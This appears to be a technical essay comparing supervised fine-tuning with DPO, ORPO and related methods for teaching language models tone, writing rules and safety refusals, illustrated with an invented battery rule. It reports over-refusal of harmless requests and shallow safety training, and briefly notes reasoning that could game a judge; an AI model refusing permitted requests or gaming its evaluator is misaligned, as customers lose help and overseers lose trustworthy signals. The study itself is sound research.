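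Penalising bad answers and training on the model's own answers may each help. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) compared many training methods and found that those that did either or both generally performed better than those that only raised the probability of good answers from a fixed set.

### When good examples make bad answers more likely

SFT on good answers can also raise the probability of bad ones. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preference pairs. The probability of the rejected answers rose too, and was sometimes higher than that of the chosen ones.

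The SFT gradient directly lowers the probability of a rejected token only where the example has a different token after the same text. Elsewhere, it raises the probability of whatever good and bad answers share. For example, "I'm sorry your battery is running down" could introduce either an offer of a replacement or instructions for opening the pack.

OPT-350M had not yet learned to write as an assistant, so much of the increase may have come from learning what a dialogue looks like. A model that already writes dialogue has less of this to learn. A whole answer's probability can also rise without its offending part becoming more likely. Hong and colleagues address the problem by adding a second term to the SFT loss, which rewards a higher ratio of the chosen answer's odds to the rejected answer's odds. This form of preference training needs no separate SFT stage or reference model.

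Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found a related weakness in a larger model. They trained Mistral-7B on 6,615 school science questions with their right answers, which raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 60% to 66%. Right answers became more probable, but plausible wrong answers became only slightly less probable. They then trained a second copy of the model on wrong answers and chose the option that the first copy favoured most strongly relative to the second. This raised accuracy to 81%, and the increase from 64 to 128 wrong answers accounted for nearly 15 points.

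Plausible wrong answers helped most. When a question asked which substance is a compound, the wrong answer "salt water" helped more than a phrase about playing the piano. This suggests that a polite, competent explanation of how to open the battery pack would make a better rejected answer than a rude or garbled one. However, the test was on science facts, and the two copies together could choose among given answers but not easily write new ones. The second copy may also have learned something about how test writers phrase wrong options.

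### Supplying the missing information

SFT can still, in principle, teach a prohibition. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the training data, so with unlimited answers to every kind of prompt, none containing an exclamation mark, the best probability for an exclamation mark would be zero. In practice, this would take a large number of examples covering a wide range of situations.

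A developer can make training more efficient by giving extra weight to the tokens that matter, such as those at the ends of sentences. But *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) notes that zero or positive weights can only change how strongly the model is trained towards an example's tokens, and can't train the model away from them.

Weighting the training examples doesn't help with coverage either. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for how a training step on one prompt changes the model's answer to another. The effect depends on the size of the update and on how similarly the model processes the two prompts. Ten thousand answers about deliveries may therefore teach the battery rule less well than a hundred about swollen batteries, old vacuums and cheap replacement cells.

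SFT can also use information about bad answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes two common approaches: having a stronger model turn mistakes into corrected examples, and keeping the mistakes but labelling them as mistakes. In a corrected example for the battery rule, a customer could ask whether to pry the pack open, and the assistant could explain why not, so that the answer states the prohibition instead of merely obeying it.

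Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, tested this idea on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They collected the model's own descriptions, found the errors and turned them into new questions and answers. If the model had mistaken a travel book for a recipe book, they added a question about whether it was a travel book ("Yes") and another about whether it was a recipe book ("No"). They then trained the model on these questions and answers, together with the correct descriptions, using ordinary SFT.

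With 10,000 images from one dataset, plain SFT improved the model's combined score on three tests of invented details by 5.1 points. Three versions of DPO improved it by 1.3 to 9.6 points, and SFT with the corrections improved it by 11.8. The corrections contained extra facts about the images, which may explain some of the gain. But when GPT-4 wrote the corrections without the researchers' list of typical errors, most of the gain disappeared on three of the four tests used for this comparison. Information about the model's specific mistakes therefore seems to have mattered.

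For a strict rule, the worst answers matter more than the averages, and DPO still did better on them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the accuracy of 500 answers on each of three datasets. On one dataset, the ten worst answers averaged 0.70 out of 10 after SFT with corrections, compared with 1.13 and 1.72 after two versions of DPO. On the other two, a version of DPO also scored highest on the worst answers, but the margins were small, and ten answers is a small sample. The researchers also say it is unclear whether their method would work for toxic language or text style.

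### Are prohibitions easier to teach than preferences?

Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that developers should concentrate on what people reject. In his view, no list can capture what makes one answer better than another, because that depends on the reader, the situation and many qualities that affect each other. Each prohibition, however, can be checked separately, and each new one narrows the range of permitted answers. With enough of them, he argues, nearly any remaining answer will be acceptable.

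This is a theoretical proposal without new experiments. It rests partly on work by Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They had Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, attempt mathematics problems with its reasoning mode off, and trained it only by penalising wrong answers. It then solved 94.0% of test problems at the first attempt, about the same as the 93.9% it reached after reinforcement learning on both right and wrong answers. Training only on its right answers, which resembles SFT, didn't improve the model.

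The penalty worked by shifting probability to alternatives that were already likely under the model. That helps when the alternatives are good, as they often were for a model that could already do the mathematics. But if the assistant's second most likely advice for a weak battery is to put it in the freezer, penalising advice to open the pack may make the freezer advice more likely.

Cheng's claim about narrowing also has a gap. An assistant that refuses every question about batteries follows a prohibition on battery advice but is unhelpful, and Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone may need positive examples. Prohibitions can also depend on context, because the company's repair technicians may need instructions that customers must never receive.

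Cheng criticises asking people which of two answers is better, which is how preference data is usually collected. He would rather ask what is wrong with an answer. A developer can use the reply to write corrected SFT examples or to design an unlikelihood penalty or a verifiable reward, as well as to supply the rejected answer in a preference pair. So even if Cheng is right about prohibitions, that doesn't confirm the rule of thumb that behaviour calls for preference training.

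## Training tone, format and writing rules

The arithmetic of the losses suggests that SFT should teach a tone or a format quickly and a strict prohibition slowly. Experiments confirm that it teaches tone quickly. The evidence on rules is less clear, partly because many researchers ask a judge which answer is better, while few count how often a trained model still breaks a rule. In some of the experiments that counted violations, SFT did at least as well as DPO.

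### A thousand examples

In 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, using SFT without preference training. People judged the answers of the resulting model, LIMA, equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The researchers explained the result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format and manner to use with people. This fits well with the work of Zhao and colleagues, who taught Gemini ten tones with several hundred examples each.

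LIMA also shows that a model can sound like a competent assistant throughout and still fail to follow some instructions. When the researchers checked 50 of its answers by hand, six did not do what the prompt asked.

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuned models with the pretrained models they came from to see what fine-tuning changes. For each token in a fine-tuned model's answer, they gave the pretrained model the preceding text and checked how it ranked that token. If the token ranked first, fine-tuning had not changed the model's top choice at that point.

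Models fine-tuned with LoRA mostly produced the same words the pretrained models would have produced. The differences were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence. Raising the number of training examples from 1,000 to as many as 326,000 hardly changed this and did not improve the answers much. Updating all the weights changed the predictions throughout each sentence, and the answers became less accurate. The wrong words often came from training examples on similar subjects.

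Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this kind of training adds style but no knowledge. They limit the claim to public collections of instructions and answers, and warn against extending it to fine-tuning in general. This limit matters because Kujanpää and colleagues taught models new facts with LoRA. They used far larger matrices than Ghosh and colleagues, whose ranks were 2 to 32, and their data covered specific documents instead of general instructions. The superficial alignment hypothesis has met a similar objection. Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2024 that models kept improving at mathematics and other reasoning tasks as the number of fine-tuning examples grew, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning only affects the manner of a model's answers.

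Both studies still help explain why tone is easy to train. Much of an answer's tone comes from how its sentences open, so a small change there makes the whole answer sound different. But a word limit or a banned character applies at every position, including the many positions where light fine-tuning changes almost nothing.

### Checking rules by program

Tone needs a judge, but a program can check many writing rules. IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google published in 2023, has 541 prompts, each with one to three of these checkable rules. A prompt might require a product description of at least 300 words without commas, or an answer entirely in lower case. The rules fall into nine groups: length, punctuation, keywords, format, language, capital letters, how the answer starts or ends, required content, and combinations such as giving two separate responses. A short script for each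 rule returns a pass or a fail.

Researchers report IFEval results in two ways. Constraint-level accuracy is the share of individual rules that the model followed. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of prompts where it followed every rule, and is usually lower. If a model follows each of three rules 90% of the time and the failures are independent, it follows all three only 73% of the time. Instruction-level accuracy is therefore more useful to a company with several rules.

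The Tülu 3 team published its models after every stage of training, which makes it possible to follow the instruction-level score along the way (rounded):

| After this stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 73% | 82% |
| DPO | 81% | 83% |
| Verifiable rewards | 82% | 83% |

SFT alone produced most of the compliance. DPO added about eight points for the smaller model and very little for the larger one, and the final stage added about a point or less. After all three stages, more than one in six answers from each model still broke at least one rule.

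These scores can't show which method is best, because each stage built on the previous one and added new data. The last stage also rewarded the model for passing the same kinds of checks that IFEval uses, so its small gain may partly reflect practice for the test. In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues at the Allen Institute wrote 58 new rules for a test called IFBench and found that many models had overfitted to the small set of rules in the existing tests.

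### Failed attempts as rejected answers

When a program can detect a broken rule, a developer can easily collect rejected answers from the model's own failures. He, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this in *From Complex to Simple* for prompts that each contained several rules.

SFT on prompts that mostly had a single rule made models slightly worse, on average, at a test whose prompts had one to five rules, while SFT on prompts that mostly had more than three rules made them slightly better. Practising rules one at a time apparently doesn't teach a model to follow several at once.

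They then built a larger training set in four steps:

1. Add rules, usually three to five, to each of 1,467 ordinary instructions.
2. Have Llama 2 13B Chat answer, and run the IFEval scripts to find which rules it broke.
3. Have GPT-3.5 repair the answer one broken rule at a time, keeping every intermediate version.
4. Use the final version as the chosen answer, and pair it with each earlier version as a rejected answer.

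The pairs are close to ideal on paper. The two answers have the same origin and differ mainly in which rules they keep. The researchers trained on them with the DPO loss plus the SFT loss on the chosen answer, because DPO alone can lower the probability of both answers. For comparison, they trained with SFT on the repaired answers and with SFT on answers that GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch. These are the instruction-level scores on IFEval:

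| Model | Chat model as released | SFT, answers from scratch | SFT, repaired answers | DPO with SFT, repaired and failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.8% | 34.0% | 38.8% | 42.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.9% | 41.2% | 46.2% | 48.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.0% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 54.0% |

The failed answers helped all three models slightly. Llama 2 13B gained two points, or 11 prompts out of 541, and Mistral gained a single prompt. Replacing answers written from scratch with repaired ones helped all three models more, and it needs no preference training.

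Surprisingly, two of the three models followed a prohibition less often after training with failed answers than after SFT on repaired answers. The overall scores don't show this difference. The prohibition was IFEval's punctuation rule, which forbids commas, much as the appliance maker's style guide forbids exclamation marks. Llama 2 13B followed the rule in 52% of cases after SFT and in 44% after training with failed answers. For Mistral, the figures were 59% and 30%. Only the smaller Llama did better with failed answers, at 24% compared with 8% after SFT.

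This result is consistent with the argument that SFT is weak at prohibitions, because SFT pushes hard against an unwanted token when the token is common. In the training set, Llama's first attempts had obeyed the comma rule in fewer than 1% of cases. The best of these models still used commas in two answers out of five, far above the rate at which SFT's push should fade. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can make a frequent violation less frequent, but it doesn't test whether SFT can remove a rare one.

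Length rules were harder to teach. Training with failed answers beat SFT on repaired answers by one to four points in all three models, but the trained Mistral model followed length rules less often than the released one (46% against 50%), and no Llama model reached 50%. Part of the problem was that the repaired answers followed only about half of the length rules, even after GPT-3.5's corrections. Across all types of rule, only 35% of the "chosen" answers followed every rule in their prompt. A developer can improve the data by running the checker again and discarding chosen answers that fail. When He and colleagues did this for Llama 2 13B, training on the 515 answers that passed gave about the same results as training on all 1,467.

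They also tested the models on other rules. On CELLO, a Chinese test of complex instructions, Llama 2 13B's score rose from 40.2 to 56.1 after SFT, but only to 44.2 after training with failed answers. On FollowBench, whose rules hardly overlap with IFEval's, the overall scores were nearly equal. But on 200 new prompts with the same types of rules in new wording, training with failed answers did better, at 19% against 15%. Contrasting good and bad answers seems to have made the model better at following the types of rules in the training data, but not rules in general.

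These models are old, and current ones of similar size do much better on IFEval. The percentages are more outdated than the comparison between the methods. But stronger models break such rules less often, so their developers are more likely to be dealing with rare violations, which this experiment didn't cover.

### Learning what not to answer

Some rules tell a model to avoid the answer it would normally give. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied a very simple case, with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Almost any city except Madrid is a good answer. Eight models that had answered the plain question correctly repeated that answer to the negated question in 37–71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in about half. Models repeated the answer more often when they had been more confident of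 it originally.

The researchers then trained Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, on about 15,000 pairs of plain and negated questions. All the methods used the same questions, the same number of passes and the same penalty for changing answers to the plain questions:

- SFT trained the model to give another answer of the same kind, such as "Lisbon", drawn from a different question.
- Unlikelihood training only penalised "Madrid".
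- DPO used "Lisbon" as the chosen answer and "Madrid" as the rejected one.

A fourth method, ALiT, used no example answers. It measured how the word "not" already shifted the model's token scores, exaggerated that shift until another answer scored highest by a sufficient margin, and trained the model to match the result. The margin was larger when the model had been more confident.

The table gives results on new questions from the same source. The second column is the product of two of the published figures and shows how often the new answer was both different and of the right kind. Diversity is the share of answers within each kind that differ from that kind's most common answer.

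| Training | Answer changed | Changed to the right kind of answer | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 58% | 91% |
| SFT | 97% | 97% | 8% |
| Unlikelihood | 100% | 54% | 75% |
| DPO | 100% | 43% | 74% |
| ALiT | 97% | 96% | 87% |

After DPO, the model never answered "Madrid", but more than half of its answers no longer named a city, so it did worse than the untrained model on the stricter measure. The DPO loss allows this because it doesn't require the chosen answer to become more likely. Unlikelihood training had the same problem for a simpler reason, which is that its loss doesn't reward naming a city. Similarly, an assistant trained not to tell customers to open the battery might suggest putting it in the freezer instead.

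After SFT, the model still gave the right kind of answer, but a single answer made up about 92% of its replies of each kind. A model that always answers "Paris" changes the answer when asked for the capital of Spain, but not when asked for the capital of France. Yoon and colleagues found this pattern when they separated the questions by whether the original answer was also the model's most common substitute. SFT raised the share of changed answers from 53% to 95% when the two differed, but lowered it from 34% to 19% when they were the same. SFT had taught the model a substitute that usually satisfied the rule against giving the original answer.

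The comparison covers one model with one group of settings. Developers usually run SFT on the same task before DPO, but this comparison did not. A higher beta or a separate reward for the chosen answer might have kept DPO closer to the right kind of answer. The damage would also have been easy to miss, because average scores on four standard benchmarks, including IFEval, stayed within about a point of the untrained model's for every method.

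### When style differences are the lesson, and when they get in the way

Preference training has a better record with qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. Bilibili, a Chinese video company, used SFT and then DPO to train a small chat model with 1.9 billion parameters. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes length control as a typical success of DPO but gives no figures for length. On an internal test of about 300 prompts, scored out of 3, the model rose after DPO from 2.47 to 2.59 for writing and only from 2.14 to 2.18 for following instructions, while knowledge fell from 2.22 to 2.12. With about 60 prompts per category, none of these differences is reliable.

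Li and colleagues sensibly explain the pattern by arguing that a writing prompt has many good answers, and that comparing answers can teach a standard of quality, while a single example teaches one solution. If they are right, preference training is most useful for teaching taste. That partly supports the rule of thumb that behaviour calls for preference training, but gives little reason to use it for teaching precise rules.

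The results of style training depend heavily on how the training pairs are constructed, as an experiment with fictional characters shows. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, Zhu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite neutral Chinese sentences in the voices of eight characters. In one sentence, the speaker has no special plans for the weekend and will keep training. Asked to rewrite it in the voice of Zhongli, a reserved video game character, a model trained with plain SFT returned it almost word for word. GLM-4.7, a much larger model working only from a prompt, filled it with references to alchemy and contracts from the game that were not in the original.

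Zhu scored how close each sentence came to the character's usual style, and set the score to zero if the meaning had changed too much. Plain SFT scored 0.537. Adding a description of the character's vocabulary, sentence structure and attitude, and a written plan before each answer, raised the SFT score to 0.610. A DPO stage after that raised it to 0.632. Better SFT examples therefore improved the score about three times as much as DPO did.

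To create the rejected answers, Zhu removed the list of typical words from the prompt and had the model write the sentence again, which produced a faithful but bland version. The first attempt at DPO left the score at 0.610. The sentences came closer to the characters' style but kept less of the original meaning. The model could soon distinguish every chosen answer from every rejected one, which Zhu attributes to the answers having different written plans as well as different sentences. Zhu then gave both answers in each pair the same plan, so that only the sentences differed, and this version produced the gain.

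The human raters and the language model judge favoured different models. Five people rated the sentences from 1 to 5 for naturalness and scored the DPO model slightly higher than plain SFT, at 2.83 against 2.60. The language model judge rated plain SFT as more in character, at 3.80 against 3.14. Zhu suggests that planning makes the sentences more deliberate and less spontaneous. A company training a brand voice should decide whose judgement matters most before choosing a metric.

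Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, had the same difficulty with DPO on a larger and more practical task. From 3,021 comments that 61 experienced teachers had written on students' essays, they used those on half of the assignments to train two models with seven and eight billion parameters. For DPO, the chosen answer was a teacher's comment and the rejected answer was a model's comment on the same essay. The loss collapsed almost at once, because teachers and models write so differently that superficial style was enough to tell their comments apart. After training, the models gave much the same kinds of feedback as before.

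SFT made the models ask questions more often, but it overshot the teachers' rate. Teachers put questions in 27% of their comments and untrained models did so less often, but after SFT the models did so in 41.5%. Many of these questions were stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?", and the models repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers did. Only 75% of the models' comments passed the researchers' checks for accuracy and relevance.

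In principle, the SFT loss is lowest when the model asks questions exactly as often as the teachers do. The overshoot may come from the filter, since the 41.5% covers only comments that passed the checks, and a vague question is hard to call inaccurate. A small model may also learn the form of a teacher's question more easily than the understanding of the essay that prompted it. The appliance maker should therefore count how often features such as friendly openings appear in the example answers and in the trained model's answers. If the share rises from a third to two thirds, customers will notice the formula.

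*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer and a correction allows for the judge's preference for long ones. A Llama model labelled "SFT" won 3.7% of comparisons, and the DPO model won 9.4%. The SFT model's developers had trained it on a different collection of conversations, and DPO then trained it further on new preference pairs. The gap reflects the combined effect of the extra stage and the new data, so we can't tell from it how SFT on the chosen answers from those pairs would have done.

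The same study found that DPO worked poorly on pairs of answers with close ratings and could make both answers less likely. Pang and colleagues therefore applied DPO to the pairs with clearly different ratings, then SFT to the chosen answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. This worked better than using DPO on all the pairs. However, the ratings measured overall quality. For a specific rule, the closest pairs can be the most useful, provided the small difference between the two answers is that one breaks the rule.

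### Removing overused phrases

Many companies want to ban phrases that make text sound machine-written. *Antislop* (2025) treats such a ban as a rule that a program can check, and compares enforcing it while the model writes with training the model to follow it.

The enforcing program checks the text as the model generates it. When a banned phrase appears, the program goes back to where the phrase began and makes the model continue differently. In the researchers' tests, this removed every banned phrase without lowering their measures of quality, but the backtracking reduced output per second by 69–96% with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 phrases.

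For users who can't accept that, the researchers built a training method called FTPO. Their software finds phrases a model overuses, generates preference data about them, and trains the model to prefer other tokens at those points. Once the preferred tokens lead by a set margin, training stops increasing their lead, and additional penalties discourage changes elsewhere. FTPO did better than DPO on the researchers' own measures, which is plausible because FTPO targets the few tokens that cause the problem, while DPO trains on whole answers. The tests covered only creative writing and relied on automatic measures, and the researchers recommend repeating them with human readers.

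The appliance maker bans only one character, so a program can replace each exclamation mark with a full stop without any training. The company can also ask the model to shorten any answer over 120 words. Training makes sense for these rules when such repairs are too slow or spoil the text.

### Measuring whether a rule holds

A company that wants to know whether a model follows the company's own rule needs the violation rate, which is the share of answers in the rule's scope that break the rule, and an estimate of how uncertain that rate is. A single benchmark score isn't enough to determine whether the model follows the rule.

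If none of 300 answers breaks the rule, the true violation rate could still be 1%, because a model with that rate produces 300 answers without a violation about 5% of the time. As a rough guide, n answers without a violation show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. To show that it is below one in a thousand, the company needs about 3,000 answers without a violation.

Comparing two models takes large samples too. In the invented example of the sealed battery, the assistant gave the forbidden advice in 9 of 500 answers without the rule in its prompt and in 2 of 500 with it. If the rule had made no difference, the 11 failures would still split at least that unevenly by chance about 7% of the time. The rule probably helped, but these samples would be too small to distinguish its result from that of another method that failed in 4 of 500 answers.

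These calculations treat the answers as independent. Twenty samples for each of 25 questions also make 500 answers, but if one question accounts for most of the failures, the company learns little about how the assistant would handle other questions from customers. Writing more questions and taking fewer samples of each is usually better. The company should also look at the worst questions separately, because the assistant may fail half the time on one question even when its average failure rate is 1%.

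The test should include topics that are missing from the training data. If all the training examples concern deliveries and repairs, the test should include complaints, congratulations on a purchase, and requests for a cheerful advertisement, where the model is much more likely to use an exclamation mark. Yoon and colleagues' result is a reason to include cases where the model's usual way of complying won't work. For example, if the assistant has learned to keep answers short by leaving out the last step of the instructions, a question whose last step is the important one will reveal the problem.

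Long conversations need their own test. If 1% of answers violate a rule and violations are independent, a conversation with 30 answers has about a 26% chance of containing at least one. The rate may rise as the conversation grows, because the instructions are further back and the model continues from its own earlier text. The developer can check for this by plotting the violation rate against each answer's position in the conversation. Some test conversations should also begin with an answer that already breaks the rule, or with a customer who ends every sentence with three exclamation marks.

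Each answer should get a second mark for whether it did the job. An empty answer satisfies every word limit, and the model trained with DPO always avoided "Madrid" but gave many useless answers. For the battery rule, the developer would count the answers that both avoid the forbidden advice and tell the customer what to do instead.

When a program can't detect violations of a rule, a language model can act as judge, but its errors matter more as violations become rare. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of good answers. A model that never breaks the rule will then appear to break it in one answer out of 50, and more training won't lower that figure. Someone has to read the flagged answers, as well as a random sample of the unflagged ones to find violations the judge missed.

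## Training refusals and safety limits

The appliance maker could eliminate dangerous battery advice by making its assistant refuse every question about batteries, but that would be useless to customers. A safety limit separates requests that a model must refuse from harmless requests that closely resemble them. Developers therefore have to track both harmful answers and over-refusal, which means refusing requests that the model should answer.

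Over-refusal can easily affect more people than correct refusals protect. Suppose 100 of 10,000 battery questions ask for help opening the pack. An assistant that refuses 98 of those and a tenth of the rest protects 98 customers but turns away 990 with other questions.

Paired examples can show a model both sides of the boundary. For the sealed battery, they could look like this (all invented):

| Request to refuse | Harmless neighbour to answer |
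|---|---|
| How do I open the battery pack to replace a cell? | How do I take the battery pack off to replace it? |
| Which screwdriver fits the screws on the battery pack? | Which screwdriver fits the screws on the brush head? |
| How do I clean the contacts inside the pack? | How do I clean the contacts on the outside of the pack? |
| Write a guide for customers on opening the pack. | Write a notice telling customers why they must not open the pack. |

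The model should decline the requests on the left, explain why and offer a safe alternative, such as a replacement pack. It should answer the requests on the right normally.

The neighbours matter because an SFT example also changes a model's answers to similar prompts. Training only on refusals makes the model more likely to refuse any prompt that mentions a battery pack. Including the neighbours counteracts this where the prompts are alike, so the model can do well on both kinds of example only by using the words that differ.

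Preference pairs can mark the same boundary. The rejected answer would be competent instructions for opening the pack if the request is on the left, and a needless refusal if it is on the right.

### A few hundred safety examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested whether SFT can teach safety. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe reply written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. The researchers trained three models on the mixtures, including the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, using LoRA without preference training.

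Researchers read 50 answers to malicious instructions from LLaMA trained without the safety examples, and 44 were unsafe. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. The models did about as well as before on general benchmarks. This is good evidence that SFT can teach safety, although the scores were averages of another model's ratings and don't show how often the trained models still broke a particular rule.

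Bianchi and colleagues also asked the models 50 harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as where one can shoot a photo. The model trained with the most safety examples (2,000, about 9% of its data) was overly cautious in answering more than half of these questions. This was probably because the added examples included many requests to refuse but few harmless requests that resembled them.

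The wording of the requests mattered too. Training on harmful questions ("How do I...?") protected less well against harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") than training on instructions did. Models also rejected a hateful claim when asked for their opinion of it, but wrote arguments for it when told to. An assistant that correctly says battery packs are dangerous to open might therefore still write a guide to opening them, so the company should include both questions and instructions in its training data.

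Bianchi and colleagues tested models with pairs of safe and unsafe instructions about physical safety, a method a company could copy. In one pair, the safe instruction was to explain why riding a bike reduces pollution, and the unsafe one was to explain why putting a potato in a car's exhaust pipe reduces pollution.

### Comparing both errors

Bianchi and colleagues didn't compare SFT with preference training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, did, starting from three pretrained models. They used ordinary SFT, SFT on examples with written reasoning about whether a request was safe, and ORPO, the preference-training method that Hong and colleagues introduced. They measured harmful answers on 420 prompts and over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous:

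| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 4.3% | 24.0% |
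| | ORPO | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Ordinary SFT reduced harmful answers in every model but was the worst method for both harmful answers and over-refusal. ORPO gave the fewest harmful answers. Its lead was larger on a second set of 2,000 harmful prompts, where the models gave harmful answers 3–22% of the time after ORPO and 35–48% after either kind of SFT. But SFT with reasoning led to less over-refusal than ORPO in two of the three models, and almost eliminated it in Gemma.

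This supports preference training for safety limits, but with a large reservation, because part of ORPO's lead may come from its training data. The SFT data consisted of 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs preference pairs, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 examples for it from the collection that supplied the safety prompts. The SFT mixture may also have been poor, since safety prompts made up a fifth of it, more than twice the share that made Bianchi and colleagues' model overcautious.

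### The first words of a refusal

A model can appear safe even when training has changed little more than how its answers begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse such requests. The model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

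The researchers then tested how much those openings alone reduce harmful answers. They took the pretrained version of the model, which had received no safety training, and had it continue from the words "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The pretrained model was already able to continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its visible effect by making the opening more likely.

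Qi and colleagues tested whether training had taken this shortcut by comparing the token probabilities of safety-trained and pretrained models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The differences were much larger over the first few tokens than later on. If a safety-trained model begins a harmful answer without refusing, its training does little to make it stop.

Preference-trained models also have this fault. The developers of both chat models in the study had used reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as SFT. Qi and colleagues explain why neither method prevents it. People who write SFT examples don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

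SFT pushes harder on the first words of a refusal than on later ones, because its push on a token is one minus the token's probability. Suppose a pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, and a later word 0.9 once the refusal has begun. The push is then 0.95 on the first word and 0.1 on the later one. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove a general version of this argument for both SFT and DPO. DPO's push against a harmful answer also weakens on the later words, because they are probable once the answer has begun.

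The proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain. In the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the average probability of the later tokens was only around 0.5, so training would still push on them with about half of the maximum strength. The argument therefore explains why the early tokens change most, but not why the later ones barely change.

Other results suggest that the depth of safety training is a matter of degree. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of unsafe answers. Standard DPO suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens by an average of 3.3 on the study's scale, and presenting the training examples in stages raised this to 9.0. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow safety training comes from selected models and settings, and doesn't show that training after pretraining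 changes only style.

Shallow training works particularly badly for the battery rule. The assistant should help a customer whose vacuum dies after five minutes, so it shouldn't open with a refusal. The forbidden advice might come in the fourth step of otherwise good instructions, long after the first few tokens.

Qi and colleagues addressed this by adding examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal, which made the effect of training reach further into the answer. The appliance maker could use SFT on similar examples, in which the assistant begins to describe opening the pack, corrects itself and offers a replacement. Clean examples leave out this situation. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to assess a request before it answers. The changes to the model's probabilities then spread over the assessment and were largest near the decision, rather than at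 the first few words.

### Teaching the text of the rules

Ordinary refusals show a model what to do without stating the rule behind it. In deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, the model learns the text of the rules and practises reasoning with them. The method has four steps:

1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant part of the written safety policy. It works out how the policy applies, then answers.
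2. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the developer keeps the good ones.
3. The developer removes the policy from the prompts and uses SFT to train the model on the reasoning and the answers.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers new requests, and a judge with access to the policy scores the answers.

The judge in the last step doesn't see the model's reasoning. If it did, training could reward reasoning that merely looks good to the judge.

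The first three steps closely resemble prompt distillation, with a safety policy in place of a document about warranties. The same SFT examples teach the model what the policy says (a fact) and how to apply it (a behaviour). For the battery, the policy could state that the pack is sealed because its cells can catch fire, that the assistant must never explain how to open it, and that questions about removing or recycling the whole pack are fine. The model can use this reasoning to tell neighbouring questions apart, even when a question isn't in the training data.

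OpenAI reported that its o1 model, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. When it compared training stages, using safety data in both SFT and reinforcement learning worked best, and using it in only one of them gave intermediate results. OpenAI was testing its own method, and o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training. But the comparison of stages suggests that SFT and reinforcement learning each help.

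### Hard cases for a separate classifier

A company can also put a classifier between the assistant and its customers to block dangerous requests or answers. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier from a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. It reads a request or an answer and labels the intent, the type of risk and whether the text is safe.

The researchers scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are really unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags):

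F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1, and one with 90% precision and 80% recall scores 0.847.

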